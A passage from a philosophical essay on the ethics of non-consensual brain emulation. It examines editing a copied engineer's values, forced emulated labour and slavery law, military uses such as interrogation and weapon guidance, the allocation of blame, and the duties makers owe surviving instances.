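Even if Petersen is right about the Person-o-matic, his defence does not cover version A. His servants never wanted anything but to serve, whereas version A began with the engineer's aims and the company replaced them. The company cannot justify this by saying that version A is now willing, just as a man who drugs a woman so that she falls in love with him cannot defend himself by saying that she now wants to stay.

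The company could reply that it edited the saved state while nothing was running, so no instance felt its old aims disappear and each new one was content from the start. If version A is the engineer, this is no defence, because the edit is like operating on a man's personality while he sleeps. If version A is a new person, the reply is stronger, because an instance that starts out content has lost no aims of its own.

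But the company would have had to find out which changes produced a contented engineer. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, whose makers cannot directly write in the values they want and have to shape them through long training. The company would probably have to start many instances, watch them object and alter them again. Whoever those instances were, they had different aims from the contented engineer's.

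The company also still has the unedited saved state. Petersen's servants have no earlier selves to consult, but the company could start version A without the edit, explain the plan and ask whether it agrees. If the unedited instance refuses and the company relies on the edited one's agreement, the company has chosen the answer it wanted.

Asking for consent afterwards does not help. Emma could not have consented to the process that made her willing to consent, because it came first. Bradley and Saad add that she cannot give informed consent while OpenMind is deceiving her, and that her agreement at one stage may not last as her mind changes. They also think consent needs stronger evidence when the treatment benefits someone else. Doctors, for example, check more carefully that a person really wants to donate a kidney to a stranger than that a patient wants an ordinary operation.

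This doesn't rule out every edit. People take drugs to control cravings or low moods, and an emulation might reasonably ask an operator to make a dull job less tedious. The operator should first explain the change to an unedited instance that is free to refuse. An instance isn't free to refuse if it expects the company to delete it for saying no. The operator should also be able to reverse the change.

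If the company is going to run version A anyway, editing it to enjoy its shifts might still spare it a great deal of misery. But the edit also removes its ability to object, and its objections were the best evidence that the company was wronging it.

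## Forced work and military use

Most of the wrongs of editing and resetting would be just as serious if the company ran version A out of curiosity. Running it for profit adds exploitation, and using an emulation in war can add the deaths of other people. Forced uploading is also easiest to excuse in war, because the work might save more people than it wrongs.

### Why a firm would want copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson used standard economics to predict how cheap emulations would affect the labour market. A firm could train one emulation for a job and then copy it a million times. Whenever the pay for a job exceeded the cost of running another copy, somebody would make one. Hanson estimates that once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful ways to tweak the emulations, nearly all wages will fall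 to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If version A cost $2 an hour to run, competition would push the price of its work down from $50 an hour to about $8 at most.

Hanson expects "spurs" to do most of the work. These copies start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close, often after a task of about an hour. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever a spur learns on the job is lost. Version A works like a spur, but it was made without the engineer's consent.

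Hanson doesn't expect most of this labour to be forced. In his account the first people scanned are volunteers, and low wages leave a slave owner little to gain. If an hour of work sells for $8 and costs $2 to run, an owner who pays no wages gains at most $6, minus the cost of monitoring. But this describes a mature market. The first company with a working emulation of a good engineer could sell its work for nearly $50 an hour, so forced scanning would be most profitable at the beginning, before most legislatures had addressed it.

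Another economist, Bryan Caplan (2016), thinks slavery would be normal. He argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not treat them as human either. Owners could pick docile people to copy. They could then start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, measure how much they produced and threaten every later copy with pain unless it matched that output.

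Caplan was answering Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson had pointed out that slaves made up only about a tenth of the population even in the Roman Empire and the American South. Total control through pain suited plantations and galleys. Complex jobs depend on motivation and judgement, so owners of skilled slaves often gave them more freedom and a share of what they earned. Hanson conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive emulation could fill a whole slave sector.

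Hanson draws on the history of owners who couldn't reset or edit anyone. A galley master could not try 100 ways of motivating the same rower on the same morning and keep the one that worked. A company that had uploaded someone by force could do this, so in that case Caplan's prediction seems more likely than Hanson's. The prediction doesn't alarm Caplan, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

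### Whether such lives could be good

Hanson argues that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or unexpected death, and could spend their leisure in comfortable virtual worlds. Productive people tend to be happier, so he thinks a vast number of emulations would find their lives worth living. He expects them to see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

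In a 2016 critique of Hanson's book for Econlib, Caplan asked why buyers wouldn't mostly copy "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also thought Hanson's reassurances backfired, including the reminder that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago. Reason's review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* questions Hanson's remark that deleting a copy made hours earlier could usually be seen as "a rather small loss".

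The remark is easier to defend for the spurs Hanson describes than for version A. Someone who splits in two after breakfast, knowing that one copy will end at five o'clock, has agreed to it, and the other copy goes home to their family, whereas no instance of version A goes home.

The link between productivity and happiness is weaker evidence than Hanson needs, because it comes mostly from people who could leave their jobs. Poverty is also the wrong comparison, because a medieval peasant living at subsistence still had children and could look forward to the harvest. Even if an instance enjoys its eight hours, Kavka's case of a child conceived to be sold into slavery shows that someone with a life worth living can still have a complaint against those who made him.

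### Exploitation, pay and domination

Wertheimer's test for exploitation compares a price with what a competitive market would produce. In Hanson's market, the competitive price of an hour's work is close to the cost of running the worker. A company that paid version A next to nothing beyond its electricity would therefore not count as exploiting it, which is a strange result.

Allen Wood's account in "Exploitation" (1995) fits the case better. He thought people fail to respect someone when they treat that person's vulnerability as an opportunity to advance their own projects, even if both sides gain. Version A can think only while the company keeps a machine running, and the company uses that dependence to get circuit designs.

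Paying version A would not solve this problem. Bradley and Saad consider depositing the market rate for Emma's work in a bank account opened for her. She would still have had no chance to look for another job, probably wouldn't have given informed consent and couldn't easily get at the money. They compare her to slaves and prisoners, saying that paying them is better than not paying them but doesn't make them free. An instance of version A would earn $400 for its shift, but the company would delete the instance before it could spend any of the money. It could leave the money to the engineer's daughter, but the company has suppressed its memory of having a daughter.

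Proper pay would do more to remove the company's motive for forcing anyone to work, because Version A would then cost as much as human engineers.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master's mood. By this standard the company dominates version A even when it treats every instance well, since it can edit or delete any of them without answering to anyone. Hanson imagines emulations who usually have a right to suicide and can sometimes veto new copies of themselves, but version A has neither power.

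Every emulation depends on whoever controls its computer, but that may not make domination unavoidable. An anaesthetised patient depends just as completely on her surgeon, yet he doesn't dominate her in Pettit's sense if courts and colleagues can hold him to what she agreed to.

### Slavery without a legal person

The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The statute of the International Criminal Court adopts the same definition. In *Slavery Convention*, a note for the United Nations, Allain explains that an enslaver need not legally own the victim, because international courts look for control that amounts to possession.

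In 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied this to workers on a Brazilian ranch. Relying on guidelines that scholars drew up in 2012, it asked whether someone controlled the workers, significantly deprived them of liberty and intended to exploit them by using, managing, profiting from or transferring them. The version of the guidelines in the database Antislavery in Domestic Legislation also mentions disposal. The Case Matrix Network quotes the appeal judges in the case of Kaing Guek Eav, who ran a Khmer Rouge prison. They described a victim who becomes a commodity for others to use, consume and finally dispose of.

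Version A fits all of this except the word "person", which the treaty's drafters wrote with human beings in mind. The company controls it completely, profits from it and disposes of it after eight hours. If version A were a person, anyone who bought it to resell would be a slave trader under the same treaty.

*Legal Personhood* says that lawyers usually call something a legal person if it holds, or at least could hold, rights or duties. It gives slaves as a central example of human beings whom the law has denied that status in full. Companies are legal persons too, so version A's owner would be one even though version A was not. No current law recognises an emulation as a person, and some laws would probably prevent such recognition.

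In 2024 the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* barred courts and other state bodies from recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, weather, plants and animals. The full act, in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* but does not define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for version A could argue that a copied human mind is not artificial intelligence, but would also have to show that the computer running it is not an inanimate object. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would leave less room for argument, since it covers any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions".

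The Ohio bill was still pending when The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) examined laws and bills in nine states. The article objects that none of them has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. It reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court. Some sponsors were worried about rivers with legal rights, and others about companies that blame accidents on their software. A law meant to deny rights to rivers could also prevent a copied engineer from bringing a case in court.

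In a discussion of a television series in which a corporation runs a digital afterlife, Marinotti and Lubin (2021) warn that the fear of deletion could force emulations without legal personhood into endless intellectual work. The law could still protect them from cruelty, as it protects dogs, which are not legal persons either. But nobody could sue on an emulation's behalf for its wages or its freedom.

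### Experiments

Armed forces could use emulations to find out how people behave under extreme stress. In *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that creates simulated humans with fully working brains and tortures them to learn how people react. He thinks this would be morally horrific if the simulated humans were conscious and perhaps acceptable if they weren't. He also holds that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original.

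The agency would find it awkward to deny that the emulations feel pain, because the experiment is useful only if they react as people do. It could appeal to integrated information theory and argue that they scream as people would but feel nothing. Without good evidence for the theory, though, the agency would risk inflicting pain on them.

Milder experiments are easier to defend because they could spare living volunteers. An army could run an emulation, for example, to learn how well pilots think after three nights without sleep. But a volunteer can quit, and if the emulation is conscious, it would suffer in the volunteer's place without being able to. Research codes give human subjects the right to withdraw, but they do not clearly cover software.

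### Interrogation

Suppose an army captures an enemy officer, secretly scans his brain and questions the emulation. Under the Third Geneva Convention, prisoners of war have to give only their name, rank, date of birth and service number, and their captors may not use any form of coercion to learn more. Not having questioned the officer himself wouldn't excuse the captors, because they would still have taken information he was entitled to withhold.

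Copying would also make interrogation much more effective. Interrogators could start 1,000 instances from one saved state and try a different approach on each. They could persuade one, for example, that the war was over and its own side was debriefing it. The interrogators would learn from each instance's mistakes, which the other instances would know nothing about.

A common practical objection to torture is that people will say anything to make it stop. Interrogators with many instances could partly overcome this by comparing their answers, since lies invented under pressure would tend to differ. They would still be fooled by a cover story the officer had memorised or anything he sincerely got wrong. Opponents of torture would therefore have to rely less on the claim that it doesn't work and more on what it does to the victim. The United Nations Convention against Torture allows no exception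 for war, but it too protects "a person".

### Conscription

States already force people to fight, and the Forced Labour Convention of 1930 makes an exception for military conscription, as Allain notes. If a state may send an unwilling 20-year-old into a battle where he could die, a general might ask why it may not use a copy of someone's brain.

Hanson calls drafted soldiers "slave-like" in his essay on slavery, so people who agree with him will not think that comparing emulations to conscripts helps justify their military use. Those who defend conscription usually say that citizens owe each other a share in the common defence. Unlike an emulation, a conscript can vote in most democracies, has a date on which he can go home, and in many countries is excused from fighting if his conscience forbids it.

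Conscription also spreads the burden across an age group or assigns it by lot, whereas copying could fill an army with copies of one man. The treaty's exception covers compulsory service to the state, so a company could not use it to justify making version B for sale. No army would have drafted a dying engineer. If he were an enemy prisoner, the Third Geneva Convention would treat forcing him to serve in his captors' forces as one of its most serious violations, though they would probably argue that they had forced only a copy.

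A state would have a stronger defence if it gave emulations citizenship and conscripted them under the same rules as everyone else, but it would then have to let them vote on the government that sent them to war.

### An emulation that kills

During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to guide a bomb by pecking at an image of its target. The American military cancelled the project before using it in combat, but nobody would have blamed a pigeon if its bomb had sunk a ship.

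Version B is in much the same position. It steers towards a shape without knowing there are people inside it, so it cannot share responsibility for their deaths. If it has no experiences, the army doesn't wrong it by destroying it along with the weapon. The company and the army still wrong the engineer by using his skill to kill people, perhaps including people he would have wanted to protect. Version B's ignorance also removes a safeguard. A soldier can hold his fire when he sees a white flag, or refuse to shoot prisoners, but version B would not recognise either situation.

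If an army used an emulation of a whole mind to pilot a weapon, the emulation would understand the mission. Its responsibility would then depend on how the army made it obey.

Threats don't always excuse killing. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot hundreds of unarmed Muslim men near Srebrenica in 1995. He said he had refused at first and that his commander told him to join the victims. In 1997 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held by three votes to two that duress was not a complete defence for a soldier who killed innocent people, though it could reduce his sentence. The later statute of the International Criminal Court allows duress as a defence, but only if the person did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he was trying to avoid.

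On the tribunal's view, an emulation that bombed a village to avoid deletion would share some of the guilt. It would usually have a stronger excuse than Erdemović, because its captors could threaten it with years of torture or reset it until it gave in. If 999 instances refused and one obeyed, the operator could put that one in the weapon. The instance that obeyed might still have acted wrongly, but the operator would have made sure that some instance obeyed.

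An army could deceive the pilot instead. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy destroys a planet while believing he is playing a training simulation. He isn't to blame for killing people he had no reason to think were real. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect they are in a simulation, so an emulated pilot could reasonably make the same mistake.

Editing an uploaded mind's values makes blame harder to assign. Harry Frankfurt held that someone can be responsible for acting on desires he identifies with, however he acquired them. Alfred Mele argued that it matters whether someone else implanted them without his consent. If Mele is right, an engineer who hated violence until an operator changed his values overnight is much less to blame for killing than a man who came to enjoy it on his own. On either view, the operator is responsible for turning the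 engineer into a killer.

### The lesser-evil defence

A government could have a far better reason than the company to run version A. Suppose it learns that a neighbouring state will launch missiles in a month and kill a million people. The neighbour already tortures emulations to make them work on its weapons. The only engineer who could design a defence in time is dying and unconscious, so nobody can ask for his consent. The government would run version A for the usual 100,000 shifts, treat each instance as kindly as it could and expect a 50 per cent chance of success.

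On average the government would save 500,000 people. If version A had a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, the government would wrong 10,000 instances on average, and each would have worked for only eight hours. Someone who cares only about outcomes would tell the government to go ahead.

#### Using people as means

Many people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five people who need them, but a driver may turn a runaway tram away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that the difference is whether the plan uses the victim. The driver could still save the five if the other track were empty, but the surgeon cannot save anyone without the patient's body.

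The government's plan uses version A as the surgeon's plan uses the patient. If instances are conscious, the government cannot reject the comparison by saying they are only software. Chalmers argues in *Reality+* that it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He asks readers to suppose that we live in a simulation and the people running it want to kill five of us to save one of their own. We would not accept that they mattered more because their world was not simulated. His argument supports giving a conscious instance equal status, but it doesn't settle what a government may do to save a million people.

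#### Where the constraint might give way

Michael Moore argued in "Torture and the Balance of Evils" (1989) that constraints of this kind yield when the consequences of respecting them become bad enough. Robert Nozick left open whether rights could give way to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Larry Alexander objected in 2000 that any threshold seems arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, killing an innocent man to save 999 people is forbidden, but becomes permissible when one more person is in danger.

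It is also unclear whether the government would reach the threshold, and it would need a view about personal identity to find out. If all the instances are conscious and each is a separate person, it uses 100,000 people to save an expected 500,000, or five for each victim, the same ratio as in the surgeon's case. If they are all one person who branches, it uses one man, though 100,000 times, and the case for going ahead looks much stronger.

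A country would also have to show that it had no better option, which is harder when minds can be copied. To fill 100,000 shifts of engineering, it needs only one willing engineer rather than thousands, and it can ask for consent before scanning. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the only man with the necessary skill is unconscious.

Even then, the government could restore version A's memories, tell each instance the truth and let it decide whether to work. An engineer who learned that a million people might die would probably start work at once, so a government should need less force when its cause is better.

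#### The rival who would do worse

The neighbour's cruelty does less to justify running version A than it seems to. Running version A does not free the neighbour's emulations. Unless it helps to end the war or deters the neighbour from making more, it only adds to the number of emulations used in the war.

Bradley and Saad's objection that the race excuse is self-fulfilling works better against some races than others. The table ranks the possible results for one state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the ranking depends on why the state is racing.

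| What the two states do | If the state wants an advantage | If the state only fears falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 4 |
| Only this state forces emulations to work | 4 | 3 |
| Both force them | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival forces them | 1 | 1 |

If two rival states would each put uploaded minds to military use only for fear of falling behind, both do best when neither does so. Mistrust is then the only reason for either to start, and a state that starts with that excuse gives its rival real cause for the same fear. Reliable inspections could end the race.

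Whatever its rival does, a state that wants an advantage does better by forcing emulations to work. If both states have these preferences, both will do so, though each would prefer that neither did. Pointing this out will not persuade either to stop alone. They would need an agreement with penalties for cheating, and cheating could be hard to detect because emulations can run in any large computer centre. But a state that has never sought such an agreement cannot claim that its rival left it no choice.

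### Who is responsible

In 1946 a British military court tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, the gas the Nazis used to murder people at Auschwitz. The court sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy to death for supplying the gas knowing what the SS was using it for. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, after the court's legal adviser asked whether he had been in a position to influence or prevent the supply. Responsibility for a forced emulation would likewise depend on what each person involved knew and whether they could have influenced or prevented it.

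Those who give the order choose the purpose, so a minister who tells a company to upload prisoners cannot blame the technicians for doing it. Commanders can also be guilty under the International Criminal Court's statute if they should have known about their troops' crimes and failed to act.

**The builders** know most about what they have made. The company chose which of the engineer's memories to suppress and which brain regions to leave out of version B, so it has the least excuse for not asking what either version might feel. It remains responsible for them after selling them. OpenMind prepares special editions of Emma for armies and totalitarian governments, and Bradley and Saad argue that it wrongs her by exposing her to the suffering these buyers are likely to cause. They doubt that licensing agreements would protect her everywhere.

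**Buyers** may know much less, since the company could tell an army that version B was ordinary guidance software. But a remarkably good product gives the army reason to ask where it came from, and the army is partly to blame if it doesn't. Once it knows the answer, every new order pays the company to continue.

**Operators** usually have the least power, and some will not know what they are running. Parfit imagined 1,000 torturers who each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of each of 1,000 victims. Together they cause agony, but each can say that nobody would notice if he stopped. Someone who buys one cheap device containing a circuit that version A designed could make a similar excuse, but an operator who starts an instance of version A could not, because he gives that instance its entire shift. A colleague might have started it if he had refused, but then the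 colleague would have been responsible.

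## What the makers owe once the emulations exist

Suppose a technician tells a newspaper about version A halfway through the sixtieth day of production. A thousand instances are four hours into their shift, and the company has already deleted 59,000 others. It still has the saved state it starts each instance from and the scan of the engineer's whole brain. The army has version B in its weapons. Switching everything off might end the scandal, but it would also end the thousand running instances.

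### Why makers owe more than bystanders

A passer-by who sees a girl drowning in a pond should pull her out, but he doesn't have to pay for her schooling. Her parents do, and anyone who pushed her in also owes her a lot. The company is like both the parents and the person who pushed her. It owes version A support because it created version A, and repair because it suppressed version A's memories. The company also can't just abandon version A, which can think only while the company's machines are running.

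Version B has a weaker claim. If it has experiences, the company owes it care, but there may be nothing to repair, because the missing regions were never part of it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare makers with employers, parents and gods. They think the comparison with employers is usually too weak, because it fits only a being that can survive on its own and takes the job willingly. The comparison with parents is closer, though a child does not start life with mature judgement. Someone who runs a simulated world has a god's powers, such as changing its inhabitants' moods or going back to an earlier save. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that anyone with such powers has a god's obligations, including a duty to prevent needless suffering. Version A needs a parent's support, but it has an adult's judgement from its first minute, so the company has no parental authority to decide what is best for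 it.

They extend these duties to anyone who buys and starts such a being, or adopts it from a previous caretaker. The army therefore can't end its duties to version B by returning it to the company. They also hold that people who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm such beings share the responsibility. If the company goes bankrupt, a state that neglected to regulate it may have to pay.

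### Stopping the work

The company should stop giving the instances work but leave them running, or save each one exactly where it is. They have spent the morning working on different circuits, so the company would need 1,000 new saved states, one for each instance. A pause of a few days would do them little harm and give a court time to appoint someone else to look after them.

If each instance costs $2 an hour, keeping them all running costs $48,000 a day, or about $17.5 million a year. At $50 an hour, version A's work so far is worth $23.8 million, enough to keep them running for about 16 months. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg reasons that if we may not pull the plug on a human being, we may not pull it on his emulation either, and that we could end up with many emulation "patients" who need expensive care. A caretaker short of money could run the instances at a tenth of the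 speed for roughly a tenth of the cost. Nobody would die, but a week in the outside world would pass in less than 17 hours of their time.

The army should take version B out of its weapons and pause it. Leaving it running with its sensors unplugged could be worse than using it or stopping it, because if version B is conscious, it might experience nothing but darkness and noise.

### Keeping the saved states

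Deletion can't be undone, so the company should keep every saved state. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest storing early digital minds so that society can compensate them later. They are writing mainly about artificial intelligence, but the suggestion also suits emulations whose makers can't yet give them a decent life.

Storing an emulation carries its own risks. The people who promised to restart it may retire first. In the 1970s, bodies thawed in a vault at Chatsworth after the money ran out, although a Californian cryonics society had promised to keep them frozen. Makers who promise to store an emulation therefore need to set aside money for it and set a date by which someone must restart it or justify the delay. They also need to secure it against piracy, which Bostrom and Shulman point out can amount to kidnapping or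 human trafficking.

Some of the 59,000 deleted instances might be recoverable. If the program always does the same thing given the same inputs, and the company recorded those inputs, an operator could rerun a shift and stop just before the deletion, which would produce an exact match of the deleted instance. But somebody would have to live through the shift again, so recovering an instance that had been miserable would mean repeating its misery. Someone who thinks the deleted instance was a separate person could also object that the rerun rescues nobody and only creates a person like the one who died. The company should keep the records, but it has no clear duty to use them.

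### Finding out what each version can feel

Basl, in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, argues that researchers who create a conscious being must try to find out what is good for it. If they cannot know, their ignorance may excuse them, but they have no excuse for experimenting on it without trying. Knowing only that it is conscious is not enough to treat it well. Chimpanzees and dogs both matter morally, but someone who treated a chimpanzee like a dog would mistreat it.

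The investigators can mostly just ask version A how it is. The person asking should not work for the company, because an instance that expects its operator to delete it for complaining will say it is fine.

Nobody can ask version B anything. It might find some of its signals frightening, or it might be like a being Basl imagines, which experiences only colours and so has no welfare to protect.

Running version B to find out could hurt it. Investigators should therefore begin with any records of its activity that the company and the army already have. If they need more, they could run it for a fraction of a second at a time with the mildest possible input, such as a grey field that slowly brightens, and stop if the activity looked like distress in a living brain. But they might not recognise distress in a few isolated regions. If they learned nothing from the records and the first short runs,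 they should leave version B in storage, since longer runs would increase the risk and be unlikely to give an answer.

### Telling version A the truth

An instance can't make a sensible choice about its future until it knows that it is a copy, that there are 999 others like it, and that the company has suppressed its memories. It also has to learn that the company deleted 59,000 instances who felt just as it does now, which is terrible to hear.

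Good doctors give a diagnosis gradually. They ask how much the patient wants to know and let her stop them, but they don't lie. The same approach would suit version A. Unlike a patient, who can ask her husband what he thinks, an instance knows nobody. It may find the other instances the best people to talk to, since only they are in its position.

### Giving back the memories

To repair what they did to version A, the makers have to switch the suppressed memories back on in the instance that is already running. Starting a new emulation from the full scan would leave that instance no better off and give the makers one more person to look after. The new emulation would remember the engineer's whole life but nothing of version A's morning.

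Even this could replace the person who now exists. In 1887 Ansel Bourne, a preacher from Rhode Island, disappeared and opened a small shop in Pennsylvania under the name A. J. Brown. About two months later he woke up as Bourne and didn't know how he had got there. His family must have been relieved, but Brown might have thought the cure sounded like death if someone had described it to him beforehand.

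An instance that has existed for four hours has less to fear from having its memories restored. If its new memories survive, they will join about 60 years of old ones, much as a patient adds a confused morning in hospital to the rest of his life. After ten years under a new name, with new friends, an instance could lose far more of what it cared about. Restoration is therefore least threatening early on, but that is also when the instance has had the least time to think about it. The makers should offer it early, never impose it, and keep the data in case the instance changes its mind. They could restore the memories in stages, beginning with childhood and leaving the illness until last, so the instance could stop at any point.

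The makers don't owe version B a similar repair. Completing it would create another emulation of the engineer, who could suffer a great deal when he learned that an army had used part of his brain to guide weapons. The makers would be risking that suffering for the sake of something that may never have felt anything.

### Letting it choose

An instance might want to live with or without its old memories, take a paid job, pause for a year or stop for good. Most of these choices depend on somebody building it a place to live. Gizmodo explains that an emulated brain needs an emulated body and surroundings, because a brain depends on input from its senses. The makers may also have to improve the virtual world if its inhabitants find it boring.

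A request for deletion is the hardest to handle, because it might be a considered decision or a reaction to shock. Where assisted dying is legal, doctors often have to wait and check that the patient's wish lasts. Pausing an instance for a month would not test this, because the instance would not think during the pause and would wake up just as upset. It has to keep running while it thinks, even if running is painful. The makers can ease its distress during this time, but only with its agreement and without changing its values. If it still wants to stop after time and honest advice, storing it against its will would be another way of controlling it.

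The 1,000 instances will not all want the same thing. Each should decide for itself whether to keep existing, and no majority should be able to vote to end the others. But they share a name, a daughter and the scan they were made from. They will need a way to make joint decisions about these, and no human institution has had to design one.

### Compensation

Paying an instance $200, for four hours at $50 an hour, would be insulting given what the company did to it. The instance mainly needs time. Running one instance for 30 years would cost about $526,000, and running all 1,000 would cost about $526 million, roughly 22 times what version A has earned. If the company had to pay only its profits, most of the instances would get little or no life.

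The company can't pay the deleted instances. Money that goes to the survivors also compensates for the deletions if all the instances are one person, but not if they are separate people. Germany faced a similar difficulty in 2000, when its government and industry set up a fund of ten billion marks, mainly for people whom the Nazis had forced to work. The fund paid about 1.66 million people, but heirs could claim only if the victim had lived until February 1999.

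A court should still make the company pay for the 59,000 deletions and give the money to the surviving instances. Otherwise, the company would owe less because it had deleted so many of its victims, and the next company would have a reason to delete all of theirs.

### When the original wants the copy deleted

In the secret-scan case, the engineer is alive and well. Suppose he learns about version A from the newspaper and demands that the company delete every copy of his mind, but one instance asks to go on living.

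The man who was copied has a strong complaint, because the company took the contents of his head. He may feel that the violation will last as long as any copy does. If the instance recovers its memories, it will know his passwords and everything he has ever been ashamed of, but it stole nothing and did not ask to be made.

If the engineer wants a spare saved state deleted, he should get his way, provided nobody has started it and no instance needs it. In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), a dispute over a divorced couple's frozen embryos, the Tennessee Supreme Court held that the partner who wants to avoid becoming a parent should ordinarily prevail if the other has a reasonable chance of becoming one by other means. The engineer has at least as good a reason not to want another copy of himself in the world, and deleting a file that has never run doesn't kill anyone.

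A running instance is different, because the engineer has a right to be free of this copy but not to have somebody kill it. Judith Jarvis Thomson drew a similar distinction in "A Defense of Abortion" (1971). She argued that a woman may refuse the use of her body to a foetus, even if it is a person, but has no right to its death if it survives the separation. The engineer can insist that his copy take another name, make no more copies of itself, stay out of his bank accounts, keep his confidences, and leave his family alone unless they want to meet it.

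The engineer has no right to demand the instance's death, whether or not the instance is the same person as him. If it is a new person, he has no more right to its death than a man has to the death of a child whom a clinic conceived with his stolen sperm. If both are continuations of the same man, each has lived his own life since the scan, and neither can consent to the other's death.

The engineer might point out that he is certainly conscious and the instance may not be. But if the instance accepts those limits, he would lose only some privacy and peace of mind by letting it survive, whereas it could lose everything if deleted. A 10 per cent chance of killing someone is too high to justify deletion for the sake of his peace of mind. If the chance were one in a million, his interests should probably prevail. No one can say exactly where the threshold lies between the two.

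The conflict over the full scan is harder and may have no fair solution, because neither the instance nor the engineer has a claim that plainly defeats the other's. The instance needs the scan to recover its past, while the engineer wants the company to destroy the scan. If both are the same man, the memories belong equally to both. If the instance is somebody new, it is asking for a share of what the company stole, although without it the instance will remain an amnesiac permanently. An independent party could seal the scan and restore only the memories that the engineer agreed to release, perhaps his schooldays but not his marriage. The instance would then get only part of a past, and the engineer would have to live with a copy that knew more about him than he wanted.

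### What the family can ask for

If the engineer is dead, his family have a claim to know what the company did. The scan also contains secrets they told him, so they may reasonably demand that no investigator browse his memories out of curiosity.

The dead man's relatives have no right to decide whether version A lives. They can make some decisions about his body, but a conscious instance is not part of his remains. His widow may find it unbearable that 1,000 machines have her husband's character, and she need never speak to any of them. His daughter may want her father back and beg an instance to accept his memories. It should hear her request if it is willing to, but it doesn't have to agree.

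Argentina has had to weigh similar claims. Its military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 took babies from prisoners and gave them to other families, and the babies' grandmothers have been looking for them ever since. In 2003 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force Evelyn Vázquez, by then an adult, to give blood that might prove whose child she was. In a separate case in 2009, it allowed investigators to test DNA from a person's belongings instead. This meant grandparents could learn the truth without anyone touching an unwilling person's body or requiring that person to love a family they had never met. The engineer's daughter could likewise learn that version A exists without version A having to become her father.

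Property would be a more ordinary problem. If version A is the engineer, it could ask for its house back, and so could the other 999 instances. The simplest solution would be to let the family keep what they inherited and make the company pay the instances.

### Whether anyone may use the designs

Version A has produced nearly 60 days' worth of circuits, some of which may be useful in pacemakers. The closest precedent is the long argument over medical data from the Nazi camps. At Dachau in 1942 and 1943, Sigmund Rascher and other doctors put about 300 prisoners, at least 80 of whom died, in tanks of icy water and recorded how their bodies cooled and which methods of warming revived them.

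In the 1980s the American hypothermia researcher Robert Pozos wanted to republish the results of Sigmund Rascher's experiments on prisoners at Dachau, because no decent researcher could cool volunteers to such low temperatures. He thought the data might help save people who fell into cold water. Arnold Relman, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to print them. Opponents felt that citing the experiments would treat murder as a contribution to science. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger argued in the same journal that the data were worthless, because the records were incomplete and inconsistent and Rascher was a habitual liar.

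Berger's argument, which lets people avoid the moral question, doesn't apply to version A, because an engineer can test a circuit on a bench without trusting its designer. A closer case is Eduard Pernkopf's anatomical atlas, which surgeons still consult and whose superb drawings probably show victims of Nazi executions. In 2017, Rabbi Joseph Polak, a Holocaust survivor, concluded that surgeons may use the atlas to help patients as long as they make its origins known.

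The same rule would permit the pacemaker, but not a cheaper television. The rule needs two additions. First, none of the money should go to the company or its investors. The Nazi doctors could not profit from what American surgeons did decades later, but an uploading company could profit from a rule that let it sell whatever it had finished before anyone caught it. Second, whoever wants to use the designs should ask the surviving instances of the people who made them. This holds even for a life-saving device, where it would be right to override a refusal.

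### Protecting emulations from their makers

These duties are worth little if nobody makes the company carry them out. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, which says that one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he may withhold it at his discretion. Chomanski treats this as a matter of degree. A person is less vulnerable if more people could supply what she needs, if she needs it less badly, or if rules limit when a supplier can refuse. An airline passenger also depends on others for her life, but only for a few hours, and she chose to board. Version A needs computing time to exist, can get it only from the company, and never agreed to depend on the company.

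#### The genie's offer

Chomanski asks whether anyone may create a person in that position. He imagines that a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also put a device in the child's body that only a man called Balthasar can control. With it, he can change the child's personality, mood or intelligence, or kill the child at the press of a button. If Balthasar refuses the offer, the embryo will never develop.

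Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone always does what justice requires, but not in a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty. Inspectors would be no help there, because they would be cruel too. Most real people fall between these extremes, so whether Balthasar may accept in our world depends largely on whether he has a selfish reason to treat the child well.

Someone who shares Pettit's view of domination would object even in the world of saints, because the child can never do anything without Balthasar's permission, however freely he gives it. But the cases support Chomanski's practical point that emulations need institutions that still work when the people in charge are selfish.

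#### Competing protectors

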